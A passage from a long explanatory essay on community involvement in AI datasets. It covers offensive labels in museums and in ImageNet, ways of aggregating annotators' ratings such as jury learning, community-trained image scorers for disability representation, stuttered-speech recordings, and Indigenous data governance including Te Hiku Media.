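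Many participants were museum staff, archivists or researchers as well as members of the communities concerned. They could judge a catalogue entry quickly, but people who rarely use museums might object to different words. Researchers working with the Catholic University of Leuven reached a wider range of people by arranging interviews about missionary photographs in five places in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They then gave the results to participants of Congolese descent in Belgium.

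The choice of which errors to tolerate also affects these communities. A tool's precision is the share of flagged words that deserve a flag, and its recall is the share of contentious words that it finds. DE-BIAS's *Final Impact assessment and sustainability report* sets a higher standard for precision than for recall because visitors who see too many false alarms may decide that the tool doesn't work. This choice is reasonable for a public website, but it leaves more insulting words unexplained.

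Explanations also need upkeep. Because of the cost, the company responsible for the tool planned to run the language-model check by default for only one year after the project ended, and then only on request. Europeana may stop displaying the explanations if nobody keeps the vocabulary up to date.

### Explaining an old term or deleting it

Museums can stop displaying an offensive title and still keep a record of its use. At the National Museum of World Cultures, the public sees a "presentation title", while the database keeps every earlier title. Someone who searches for "Eskimo" also gets the objects listed under "Inuit", and researchers can still study how the museum used the older word. Ciraj Rassool, a historian who contributed to *Words Matter*, says this approach aims both to end the racism built into museum records and to document its history. Where museums keep the old titles and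 explain the change, critics of renaming have a weak case for accusing them of rewriting history.

Dataset makers have more often deleted the offending material. ImageNet had 2,832 categories for people, including "loser" and "kleptomaniac". Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen drew public attention to the offensive ones in 2019, and ImageNet's makers removed many categories. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2020), written by a group that included members of the ImageNet team, classed 1,593 of the 2,832 as unsafe. Some were slurs. Others, such as categories for religion or sexual orientation, could offend when applied to a stranger's photograph. Graduate students in the researchers' department made these judgements, so the people named by the categories had no formal say in which ones were removed.

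Of the remaining 1,239 categories, the researchers found only 158 that people could easily picture. This suggests that many of the categories were unsuitable even though they were not offensive. A photograph cannot show that somebody is a kleptomaniac, so a model trained on that category can only learn what the pictures happened to have in common.

Tiny Images contained nearly 80 million pictures, which its makers collected by searching the web for nouns from WordNet and shrank to 32 pixels square. An audit by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found offensive pictures and labels that were slurs. In 2020 the makers withdrew the dataset permanently, explaining that it had too many pictures, at too small a size, to check reliably by hand.

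Huang and Liem accept that removal prevents new models from making harmful inferences, but they point out that it also cuts the link to models already trained on the data. If an older system applies an insulting label to someone, investigators may need the original category and its pictures to find out why. Researchers studying how the insult got into the dataset need them too. (Copies of withdrawn datasets also stay in circulation, often without any warning.)

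The case for deletion is stronger in training data, however, than in a museum. People can read a museum's explanation of an offensive term, but a conventional image classifier learns from pictures paired with categories, and documenting that a category is a slur won't stop the model from applying it to a new face. The museum's separation of public titles from stored ones suggests a compromise. Dataset makers could remove the category from the training version and keep its name, its history and the reasons for its removal in a separate record. Researchers could apply for access to the pictures where keeping them would not harm the people they show. Some of those people never agreed to be in the dataset, and preserving their photographs as historical evidence would continue the original wrong.

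Deletion can do more damage in a text dataset. A word filter like C4's removes abusive pages, but it also removes pages by or about the people a slur targets.

### Twenty raters and one message

Annotators often disagree even when the label scheme contains no offensive words. Suppose 20 people rate whether a message is abusive. Four belong to the group it targets, and all four say yes. Of the other 16, only three agree. The message therefore has seven votes out of 20, or 35 per cent. A dataset maker can treat these votes in several ways:

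| Method | What it preserves | Result for this message |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common answer | Not abusive |
| Soft label | The share of raters choosing each answer | 35 per cent abusive, 65 per cent not |
| Models of individual annotators | A predicted answer for each rater | Ideally, yes from all four in the group and from 3 of the other 16 |
| Jury learning | Predicted answers, weighted by a chosen jury | About 59 per cent abusive if the group has half the seats |

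Majority vote treats the seven people as mistaken. A model trained on many such labels learns to label messages like this one acceptable, even though everybody in the target group who read it disagreed. Collecting more ratings from the same population doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the majority's opinion more precise.

A soft label records the proportion of raters who called the message abusive, here 35 per cent. If a model gives the message a probability *p* of being abusive, the usual training penalty is −0.35 log *p* − 0.65 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 0.35, so the model learns to match the raters' proportion. But a platform that removes messages only when *p* exceeds 0.5 will still leave this one up. It could lower the threshold to 0.3, though it would then also remove messages that seven unconnected people disliked for seven different reasons. The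 soft label is 35 per cent whether the objections come from a united minority or from unconnected people, so the platform can't use it to distinguish the two cases.

Soft labels also depend on who rated the message, and a small set of raters, like a small panel, can leave out a minority. If five raters were drawn at random from these 20, there would be a 28 per cent chance that none of them belonged to the targeted group.

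Models of individual annotators keep track of who gave each answer. In one common design, the annotators share part of the model, which processes the message, and each has a separate output that predicts their answer. The developer can then compare predictions between groups and see whether members of a group agree with one another. The method needs enough ratings from each person to learn their habits, which favours long-term annotators over those who contribute once. Keeping records of individual opinions also creates a privacy risk, particularly if they include each person's ethnicity or sexuality.

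*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that builds on these individual predictions. The model's user specifies a jury, for instance 12 people of whom six belong to the targeted group. The system picks suitable annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the message, and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries because any single draw might be unusual. The annotators don't need to have seen the message, so the jury in this example can include six members of the group even though only four rated it.

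If the wider pool divides as the 20 raters did, all six jurors from the group would call the message abusive, as would 3/16 of the others on average. The expected share of jurors calling it abusive is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3/16, or about 59 per cent. About 71 per cent of juries would have a majority for "abusive", and the other 29 per cent would split six to six because no juror from outside the group would call the message abusive.

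The outcome depends on how many seats the group gets. With four seats, the expected share is 46 per cent, and with five it is 53 per cent. The ratings don't determine whether four or five is correct. Majority vote hides the same choice, because it gives the group whatever share it happened to have among the annotators (in this case a fifth). Jury learning at least requires someone to state a number that others can challenge. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to compose their own juries, the juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

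The jurors have less influence than the word "jury" suggests, however. Unlike real jurors, they never meet, so they cannot persuade one another, and most of them never see the message. A developer also decides how many seats each group gets, and can change the number later. If the developer then said that the targeted group had "decided", this would be a clear case of what Coyne calls misattribution. The community could have much more authority if its own representatives set the jury's composition and checked a sample of the predicted votes against what members actually said.

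### What annotators' identity predicts

Reserving seats for a group makes a difference only if its members tend to answer differently from other people. Results from recent studies conflict on how often they do.

For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked people selected to cover many combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate the safety of 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. Groups differed significantly in what they considered harmful, and the differences depended on the content.

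*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias and Model Explanation* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect among people who labelled sexism in tweets. It attributes only about 8 per cent of the variation in labels to annotators' demographic characteristics, and far more to the content of the tweet.

The closest thing to a null result comes from *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models to predict individual people's answers in five annotation tasks. Giving the models demographic details improved the predictions, but mostly because the models learned how particular annotators behaved. They learned little about how demographics relate to answers in general. A combination of age, gender, ethnicity and education can be so unusual that it almost identifies a single annotator.

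These findings can be reconciled because a group can differ sharply on a few items and hardly at all on the rest. In the example, 100 per cent of the targeted group and about 19 per cent of the others call the message abusive, a gap of about 81 percentage points. If one message in 20 produced such a gap and the rest none, the average gap would be about 4 points. A study that reported only the average could reasonably describe identity as a weak predictor, but a filter that ignored identity would fail the group on the messages aimed at them.

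The weak results are still evidence against the common shortcut of recruiting a few people from each demographic category and assuming that each one speaks for it. They are even stronger evidence against asking a language model to answer "as a disabled woman" instead of recruiting disabled women. Experience may matter more than category. For example, a woman who has moderated an online forum may recognise a veiled threat that another woman of the same age and ethnicity would miss. A project looking for harms should therefore probably ask annotators about their experiences as well as their demographic categories.

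How much this matters depends on why the group has seats. If annotators provide evidence, in Coyne's terms, and the group's answers don't differ from other people's, a developer loses little by giving the group fewer seats. If the group has authority over how a system treats its members, it doesn't matter that membership is a poor predictor of their answers, just as citizens' right to vote doesn't depend on whether their age predicts their choice.

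### Who writes the list of labels

All of these methods combine answers to a question somebody has already written. A rater offered only "abusive" and "not abusive" can't label a message as a threat or a joke between friends, just as the labeller could not add digital Braille to her list. More votes or a bigger jury would help raters choose between the two labels, but would not let them add a third.

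The portrait of Isabella shows why the difference matters. If the Rijksmuseum had asked 1,000 people in 2015 to choose among the painting's known titles, they might well have preferred "Portrait" to the racial ones. No method of counting the votes could have produced "Isabella", because it was not yet on the list. Somebody had to reject the available titles and search the artist's papers for a better one.

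Another Rijksmuseum painting shows the limits of fixed categories. Its title names the Dutch ambassador Thomas Hees and his nephews Jan and Andries, and adds "a Servant". The servant, also called Thomas, had probably been enslaved in Africa before Hees brought him to the Netherlands, where slavery was officially forbidden. In *Words Matter*, the curator Eveline Sint Nicolaas asks whether "servant" is right for a man who had no means of leaving. An annotator who could choose only "servant" or "slave" would have to misstate either his legal status or the conditions he lived in. Sint Nicolaas suggests giving his name, as the title does for the nephews, and perhaps calling him an "enslaved servant".

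High agreement among annotators doesn't prove that a label scheme is sound. Dutch official statistics used to divide "allochtonen", people who were born abroad or had a parent who was, into Western and non-Western. They counted people from Japan and Indonesia as Western and people from Suriname and the Antilles as non-Western. Annotators with a list of countries could apply this rule almost perfectly. In 2016 a government advisory council recommended dropping the word "allochtoon", partly because people used it imprecisely. Esther Peeren, a professor of cultural analysis, replies in *Words Matter* that the problem is the opposition between "Western" and "non-Western", because it rests on colonial and racist assumptions. More precise definitions would have made the sorting more consistent without removing those assumptions.

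Peeren thinks there is no neutral vocabulary to replace the old one. "Migrant" and "Muslim", two proposed substitutes for "allochtoon", soon took on associations of their own. A community therefore can't give dataset makers a permanent list of correct terms, but it can decide which distinctions are worth making for a particular purpose, and whether a model should sort people by them at all. For example, a hospital may need to record which language a patient speaks but have no use for a category of "non-Western" patients.

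People sometimes comment on a description even when nobody has asked them to. According to a label at the Tropenmuseum, Jacobus Capitein, a formerly enslaved theologian, had defended slavery "as a black man". A visitor apparently covered those four words with chewing gum. Robin Lelijveld, a researcher at the museum, wondered whether the phrase revealed the staff's surprise that a Black person had held this view, given how rarely labels mention that someone is white. Most annotation software would have recorded nothing useful about such an objection, because it only lets people choose a label or skip the item.

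A better form would let annotators reject the question and write down what is missing, as Tattle's contributors did when they proposed adding "profession" to its categories of abuse. The best time to ask is during a small trial, before the main annotation starts. If a project adds a category after people have labelled 10,000 messages, those messages will lack the new label even where it applies, because annotators couldn't choose it. The project then has to pay annotators to check those messages again, or tell users which labels came from the old list.

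## What community-curated data changes in a model

A community can improve a dataset's photographs and labels without changing how any AI system behaves. Researchers check for a change by testing a model before and after training on the data, using examples left out of the training. In such tests, models improved after training on the three disability organisations' ratings and on recordings made by people who stutter. It is much harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the community's choices and how much from having any data about these people at all.

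### Training a scorer for each community

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, published in November 2026, tested whether a model could learn from up to 300 of a project lead's ratings, from 1 to 5, to judge pictures as that lead would. The researchers trained one Community Scorer for each organisation because a single scorer would have blended standards that the communities had worked out separately.

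If the scorer is φ, its score for a picture *x* made from a prompt *p* is φ(*x*, *p*). Training searches for the version of the scorer that satisfies

φ* = arg min E[*L*(φ(*x*, *p*), *r*)]

where *r* is the lead's rating, *L* is the loss (a penalty for a poor prediction) and E means the average over the rated pictures. In words, φ* is the version with the smallest average loss. The underlying model, Phi-4-Multimodal, answers by writing a number, so the loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the lead's actual rating. If the lead gave a picture 2 and the model had put a probability of 0.8 on 2, the loss is about 0.22. If it had put only 0.1 on 2, the loss is about 2.3.

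This loss does not depend on how far the model's wrong guesses are from the right answer. When the right answer is 2, a guess of 5 is penalised no more than a guess of 3. The researchers partly made up for this by saving several versions of the model during training and keeping the one that did best on a measure that penalises large misses more heavily. Training took between 1 hour 50 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes per community on a single graphics processor, a short time compared with the months the leads had spent on the project.

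### How closely the scorers matched the leads

The test pictures, 90 to 120 per community, came from new prompts such as "A blind cowboy riding on the plain".

Quadratic weighted kappa penalises large misses more heavily than small ones. It equals 1 − *D*/*C*, where *D* is the average squared gap between the lead's rating and the scorer's, and *C* is the average squared gap expected if the scorer's ratings were shuffled at random. Because gaps are squared, a one-point gap counts as 1 and a four-point gap as 16. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The scorers reached 0.24 for the Kenyan vision-impairment organisation, 0.46 for the Kenyan short-stature organisation and 0.44 for the American dwarfism organisation, so their squared errors were about 76, 54 and 56 per cent of those expected by chance. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored between −0.02 and 0.05.

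Most standard measures of image quality don't produce ratings from 1 to 5, so the researchers also used Kendall's tau, which only compares rankings. Tau is the number of pairs of pictures that the lead and the scorer put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.50 means they agree on the order of 75 per cent of pairs, and a tau of 0.22 means 61 per cent.

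| Method | What it measures | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Match between picture and prompt | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | What people in general prefer | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | Match with the prompt, as rated by a multimodal model | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| VQ2 | Match with the prompt, checked through questions and answers | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
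| CAIRE | Cultural relevance | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 without fine-tuning | Representation of the community, from written instructions | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | The lead's rating | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

CLIPScore did badly for an understandable reason. A picture can match the prompt "a blind person" perfectly and still be a stereotype.

The Community Scorers had the highest tau in every community, and their advantage over the untrained Phi-4 was statistically significant in all three. Their advantage over LLaVAScore was not significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the small samples, which is plausible, since the differences were all in the same direction. But the abstract's claim that the scorers align significantly better than other widely used metrics is too strong for LLaVAScore. The practical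 gain for the vision-impairment organisation was also small, because CAIRE reached a tau of 0.17 without any ratings from the lead.

Even a few ratings improved the scorers considerably. Performance levelled off at around 300 ratings, but no scorer had more than that to learn from, so the study can't rule out further gains from a much larger set. One organisation supplied fewer than 300, and its scorer was unreliable. Supplying enough ratings is a practical problem for small organisations, which may have the least time to rate pictures.

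### Filtering out bad pictures

A developer could use a scorer to decide which pictures users see. The researchers simulated this with the new pictures, keeping those the scorer rated 4 or 5 and discarding the rest. They then compared the result with the leads' ratings, counting 4 and 5 as good and 1 and 2 as bad.

Phi-4 without fine-tuning was almost useless as a filter, since it kept 95 to 100 per cent of both good and bad pictures. The Community Scorers kept only 20 to 50 per cent of the bad pictures, but they also kept only 69 to 90 per cent of the good ones.

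Suppose an image generator produces 40 good pictures and 60 bad ones. At the favourable end of both ranges, the filter would keep 36 good and 12 bad, raising the share of good pictures users see from 40 to 75 per cent. At the unfavourable end, it would keep about 28 good and 30 bad, raising the share to only 48 per cent.

The generator doesn't change in this test. It still produces the same stereotypes, but the filter hides some of them. The researchers suggest that developers could also use the scorers to select training data or to reward a generator for better pictures. Either use might change what the generator produces, but the researchers did not try them.

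### One rater, screened pictures and changing standards

Each scorer learned from a single person, which is unusual in machine learning. The researchers chose this because the leads had spent months consulting members and so had gained authority, in Coyne's sense, to speak for them. The researchers also asked for one overall rating per picture, because the leads struggled to say which of two pictures was worse when, for example, one made a disabled adult look like a child and the other left out the disability. The leads also could not consistently rate representation separately from image quality. Separate scales would also have let the researchers decide which qualities counted.

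These are good reasons for the design, but the same lead supplied both the training ratings and the test ratings. The results therefore show that a scorer can predict its lead's ratings, but not that those ratings match what members think. A lead with consistent but unusual tastes would be just as easy to predict. The American scorer had the highest tau, and its lead had consulted only people who held positions in the organisation. Asking members who had not been involved to rate the test pictures would be a fairly easy way to check whether the lead's ratings match their views.

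The leads also never saw the worst pictures, because specialists in disability first removed sexual or violent images, malformed bodies, pictures that left out the disability entirely, and demeaning associations such as a person with dwarfism drawn as an elf. The researchers ran a prompt up to ten times to get an acceptable picture. If all ten were offensive, they used one at random, as long as it wasn't sexual or violent. They wanted to spare the leads distress, which seems right. But the scorers had little chance to learn from offensive images, and the researchers warn that the scorers may be unreliable on them. A developer would therefore need a separate filter for offensive pictures. In this study, the community had no formal say in what counted as offensive.

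A scorer also preserves the lead's opinions from the time of rating. When the lead for the vision-impairment organisation re-rated some pictures after six months, he marked several of them down. He had noticed a blindfold he had missed, a cane that made no sense in the scene, and mistakes in how a guide dog looked. The researchers think he had become a more careful judge, and that having fewer pictures to rate may have helped. If so, his scorer was trained on the less careful ratings and will approve some pictures he would now reject.

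The lead's agreement with himself, a kappa of 0.54, is also a realistic upper limit for the scorer, which reached less than half of that. Retraining takes only hours, so a developer could keep a scorer up to date if somebody paid him to rate new pictures every year or so.

### Recordings by people who stutter

The StammerTalk recordings came from an online community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, which has no budget, paid staff or legal status. Its volunteers were frustrated that speech recognition worked so badly for them, and began planning a speech dataset in December 2022 (Li and Wu, 2024, *I Want to Publicize My Stutter*). Rong Gong, a co-founder who works in speech technology, led the project.

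Gong and another volunteer, Lezhi Wang, who both stutter, recorded contributors in hour-long video calls. About half of each call was a conversation, largely about living with a stutter, and in the other half the contributor read voice commands aloud. Contributors received 100 yuan (about $14). Gong adapted existing annotation guidelines with advice from speech researchers and other people who stutter, then trained professional annotators, who did not stutter, to apply them. The finished dataset contains 50 hours of speech from 72 people, according to *Our Collective Voices*.

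Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Li and Wu cite research that found a rate three to four times higher for stuttered speech than for other speech. *AS-70* (Gong, Xue and colleagues, 2024) presented the recordings as a dataset for speech recognition and stutter detection. *Our Collective Voices* reports that fine-tuning speech recognition models on the recordings can help reduce their bias towards fluent speech.

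Tests on these recordings can overstate the improvement if the same voice commands appear in both the training and test sets, since a system could do well partly by recognising familiar sentences. The organisers of a later competition, described in *Findings of the 2024 Mandarin Stuttering Event Detection and Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), divided the dataset again to prevent this overlap, which they expected to inflate the results.

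The error rate also depends on whether the correct transcript includes the stutter. If it doesn't, and a speaker says "I, I, I want to go home", a system that writes down every "I" makes two errors, while one that writes "I want to go home" makes none. Leaving out the stutter makes sense for a voice command, but the speaker may want it kept in an interview or a court record. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, call the usual practice of omitting it "default erasure". *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in ASR Technologies* (2026) recommends testing systems against several styles of transcript, since communities may prefer different ones. A community could therefore decide what counts as an error as well as what goes into the training data.

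### Gains without community control

Speech recognition also improves when the speakers have no control over the data. Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2025), in *Fine-Tuning ASR for Stuttered Speech*, fine-tuned a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, on FluencyBank, a collection made mainly for training speech therapists. They used only 2.2 hours of speech from 12 people and tested the model on 18 others who stutter. The word error rate fell from 33.9 to 16.1 per cent when people read prompts aloud, and from 22.2 to 18.4 per cent when they spoke freely.

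Mujtaba and Mahapatra then fine-tuned a personal version of the model for each of the 18 people, using that person's own recordings. When the training data included both read and spontaneous speech, error rates fell to 9.4 and 9.8 per cent. Training on read speech alone raised the error rate on spontaneous speech to 31.9 per cent, higher than before any fine-tuning. The kind of speech in a dataset can therefore matter a great deal. StammerTalk's volunteers chose well in recording both kinds, but Mujtaba and Mahapatra, whose work was not a community project, made the same choice.

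Other results fit this pattern. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports 48 per cent fewer character errors than a competition's official baseline after training on recordings of people with impaired speech. The gains were uneven, and speech affected by cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a stroke remained harder to recognise than speech affected by Parkinson's disease. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) reports that training Whisper on artificial stuttering alone also reduced its errors on stuttered input. Li and Wu object that simulated stuttering can't capture how varied real stuttering is. Still, if artificial data can bring some of the benefit, an improvement after training is weak evidence that community control is valuable.

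### More data or better choices

Suppose a system has an error rate of *E*₀ before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, its error rate is *E*ₒ if outsiders chose the data about a group, and *E*꜀ if the group chose the same amount of data itself. The total improvement from the group's data is then

*E*₀ − *E*꜀ = (*E*₀ − *E*ₒ) + (*E*ₒ − *E*꜀)

The first bracketed term is the effect of having more data about the group, and the second is the effect of the group choosing that data. Fine-tuning on StammerTalk's recordings can measure only the sum of the two. FluencyBank gives an estimate of *E*₀ − *E*ₒ, but for another language and from far fewer recordings, so subtracting that estimate from the StammerTalk total would be meaningless.

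The Community Scorer study has the same gap, since it has no scorer trained on outsiders' ratings of the same pictures. Phi-4 approved nearly everything before training, so perhaps anyone's ratings would have taught it to be more critical. Some errors, such as a cane floating in mid-air, are also obvious to a sighted person. The improvement would be evidence that the lead's particular knowledge helped only to the extent that outsiders' ratings could not have produced it.

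In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) come closest to separating the two effects. They asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to queer people, and the other applies it to people who are straight or not transgender. A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the anti-queer sentence the higher probability, so a score of 50 means no overall preference.

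Felkner and colleagues fine-tuned 16 language models on news articles about LGBTQ+ issues and, separately, on tweets about LGBTQ+ topics. The average bias score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with news and to 49.5 with tweets. Each collection had about 4.1 million sentences, so quantity can't explain the difference. An earlier paper, *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), had predicted that queer people's own writing would help more than news coverage of them.

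The average scores overstate the tweets' advantage, however. Half of the models trained on tweets scored below 50, meaning they now favoured applying the stereotypes to straight people, and these low scores offset the high ones. The average distance from 50, calculated from the published scores, was 16.5 points before fine-tuning, 9.2 with news and 7.5 with tweets. By this measure, the tweets' advantage over news shrinks from nearly eight points to less than two. News worked better than tweets for stereotypes about non-binary people.

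The community did not choose the tweets either. Felkner and colleagues collected them by searching for hashtags and the numbers of anti-trans bills, which would also have picked up tweets from allies and some spam. Tweets differ from news articles in length and style, too. The experiment is therefore some evidence that text from a community's own conversations helps more than journalism about the community, but it can't show what would happen if the community had selected the text.

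Tang and colleagues describe Sep-28k, a large English dataset of clips from podcasts about stuttering, whose annotators apparently did not stutter. The annotators' agreement on whether a clip contained a prolonged sound was 0.11, barely above chance. When researchers who stutter reviewed 2,621 of the clips, they changed the labels on more than a quarter, often because the annotators had mistaken an ordinary pause or "um" for a stutter.

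People who stutter also told Tang and colleagues that they listen for changes in breathing, and the resulting guidelines warn developers against cutting out silences before training. A developer could easily not know this, and it could plausibly affect a model. But a model trained on changed labels won't necessarily serve people better, particularly since people who stutter disagreed with one another about what they heard.

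### An experiment that would isolate choice

None of these studies isolates the effect of a group choosing its own data. An experiment could do so by changing only who chooses the data. *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026) uses a suitable method to study the value of synthetic speech. It compares speech recognition systems trained on different mixtures of real and synthetic stuttering, keeping each system's other training settings fixed. Researchers could similarly compare models trained on two collections of equal size on the same subjects, one chosen by a community organisation and the other by outside specialists. Community members who had worked on neither collection would then judge the results.

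The Community Scorer researchers could use data they already have for a rough test of what each scorer learned. The two organisations for people with dwarfism used the same 40 test prompts, so the researchers could try the American scorer on the pictures that the Kenyan lead rated, and the Kenyan scorer on those that the American lead rated. If each scorer predicted its own lead's ratings much better than the other lead's, it must have learned something particular to that lead, and perhaps to that community. If each predicted both leads' ratings equally well, the scorers had probably learned mostly what makes any picture of a person with dwarfism look wrong.

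Community control may determine whether people contribute at all, an effect that even a well-designed experiment would miss if it started with two finished datasets. StammerTalk attracted over 40 volunteers within days of its first announcement, and Li and Wu's survey of 55 contributors found that wanting to help the community mattered more to them than the money. People who stutter might be less willing to discuss their lives with a technology company. But Google collected more than 1,400 hours of speech from people with speech impairments through its own website, without handing over control. Li and Wu surveyed only people who had taken part, so they could not tell how many would have refused to record for anyone else.

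## Setting the terms on which data may be used

People who record their voices for a community project usually trust whoever runs it, but they know nothing about the developer who may download the recordings years later. Dataset makers normally ask contributors to sign a consent form that states what the project will do with their material, and attach a licence that sets terms for anyone else who uses the data.

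Both documents assume that each item belongs to someone who can give permission for it. This assumption works fairly well for a photograph of a shop owner at work, but badly for a traditional song, a family tree or a language.

### Knowledge that belongs to a group

The Library of Congress holds wax cylinder recordings, made in 1890, of the Passamaquoddy, a tribe of north-eastern North America. The singers are dead, so nobody can ask them whether an AI developer may use their voices. Even a living singer might have the right to perform a song but not to give it away. Copyright offers little help, because it protects identifiable authors for a limited time, and a traditional song may have no known author.

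One person's consent can also expose information about other people. Whakapapa, the Māori term for genealogical knowledge, connects living relatives to one another and to their ancestors, so a cousin who uploads the family's records decides for everyone else. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes Āhau, a Māori company whose software encrypts these records on a family's own devices or on a computer belonging to its kinship group, and which keeps no copy itself. New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy, so families can't rely on the law for the same protection.

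The problem with open licences is that they give everyone the same permission, though people differ greatly in what they can do with it. A village school and a technology company could both download 300 hours of speech, but only the company could afford to train a large model on it. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports the technologist Amber Craig's warning that companies will then sell Māori knowledge back to Māori people. Katharina Ruckstuhl calls this attitude to data *datum nullius*, after *terra nullius*, the legal fiction that colonised land had belonged to nobody.

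Group control also has drawbacks. Leaders may refuse a use that many members want, and knowledge that a community hides from outsiders can become hard for its own young people to find. The Māori principles set out in *Respectful Handling of Data*, a university course page, therefore keep individual consent and add that the less specific the consent is, the stronger the governance of the data should be. This seems right, because a standing committee can consider each use as it comes up, including those a contributor couldn't have foreseen.

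### Principles, labels and laws

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are the best-known statement of what Indigenous peoples want from data users. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. If a university held a tribe's recordings, collective benefit would mean that the tribe gained something from them, such as a transcription tool for its schools. Authority to control would mean that the tribe decided who else could have them. The university would have a responsibility to show how its work supported the tribe's self-determination, and ethics would require it to put the tribe's rights and wellbeing first at every stage, including in unplanned later uses.

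The Alliance wrote CARE to complement an older set of principles, FAIR, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four FAIR principles even if nobody consulted the people it describes. CARE is not binding unless a funder or an archive writes it into a grant or deposit agreement.

Traditional Knowledge Labels, run by the organisation Local Contexts, are digital tags that communities use to state where an item came from and how people should treat it. The Passamaquoddy have applied them to the 1890 recordings. A related set of ten Biocultural Labels covers research data about plants, animals and genetic material, and three Māori tribes have added these to a national biodiversity database. Communities use one of these labels to show that they have conditions of consent in place, and another to show that they are open to commercial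 use.

Kukutai describes the Traditional Knowledge Labels as "not legally enforceable" but useful to institutions and researchers who want to do the right thing. The Labels are probably less useful with AI developers, because they are written for human readers. A program that collects images may save a picture without the web page where its Label appeared.

A museum may not know which community to ask about an object, or may not have asked yet. For these cases, Local Contexts offers institutions and researchers separate tags called Notices. An "Attribution Incomplete" Notice, for example, marks a record that may not name the right people. An institution can post a Notice on its own, unlike a Label, which only a community can apply.

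Labels and open licences can also contradict each other. A museum's photograph of a ceremonial object might carry a Creative Commons licence that allows any use, beside a Label asking people not to use it commercially. (Creative Commons is a non-profit that publishes standard licences for sharing copyrighted work.) Creative Commons and the organisation behind the Labels have released joint advice on aligning their systems. Smith's *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* covers institutions' existing and future collections. A museum would be wise to consult the community before choosing a licence, because it cannot revoke a Creative Commons licence from people who already have the photograph and follow the licence's terms.

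The effect of guidance on sharing Indigenous knowledge depends on who agrees to follow it. Janke (2026) points out in *Wikimedia and GLAMs* that sharing material can be legal but culturally inappropriate. Janke's law firm helped Wikimedia Australia write a guide to Indigenous knowledge, which the organisation has adopted for its board, staff and funded projects. Wikimedia Australia also promotes the guide to Wikipedia's editors, but they don't work for the organisation and can choose whether to follow it.

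US law goes further for some museum collections. Revised regulations under the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act took effect in January 2024. Museums that receive federal money must now obtain free, prior and informed consent from descendants, tribes or Native Hawaiian organisations before they exhibit, give access to or allow research on human remains, funerary objects, sacred objects or objects that belong to a whole group. Several large museums closed or covered displays when the rule began. The act does not apply to the Smithsonian because a separate law covers it.

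The regulations define research broadly enough that photographing sacred objects to build a dataset would probably need consent. They are much less clear about photographs that have been online for years, and they don't cover ordinary baskets, portraits or recorded songs. The duty to obtain consent falls on the museum, not on a developer who copies its website.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
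|---|---|---|
| CARE principles | An international Indigenous network | Nobody, unless a contract or policy adopts them |
| Traditional Knowledge Label | A community | Nobody; it informs users |
| Notice | An institution or researcher | Nobody; it informs users |
| Creative Commons and Local Contexts guidance | The two organisations | Nobody; it advises |
| Copyright licence | Whoever holds the copyright | Anyone who needs the holder's permission |
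| US consent rule | The federal government | Federal agencies and federally funded museums |
| Signed access agreement | Whoever controls the data | The people who sign it |

### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Te Hiku Media, a charity in the far north of New Zealand, relies on the last of these instruments and on keeping its recordings to itself. It belongs collectively to five Māori tribes and began in 1990 as a radio station. Its presenters interviewed elders in Māori, and staff took tape recorders and later video cameras to important community meetings. Te Hiku's own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), describes a meeting in 2013 at which elders and other native speakers passed the resolutions that led to the charity's digital work. A year later, the charity opened an online archive to reach the 84 per cent of the tribes' members who lived elsewhere.

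By 2017 Te Hiku Media had digitised thousands of hours of recordings, and transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. According to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, it then worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, to automate the transcription. A government fund for the Māori language helped pay for the work.

A speech recognition system learns from recordings paired with the exact words spoken. Te Hiku began with elders because the archive held their voices. Keoni Mahelona, its chief technology officer, said that this didn't produce enough speech and that the project also needed children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. Te Hiku ran a public campaign, Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"), asking people to read phrases aloud. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more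 than 2,500 people signed up in ten days. They read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku attributes the response to the trust it had built as a tribal radio station.

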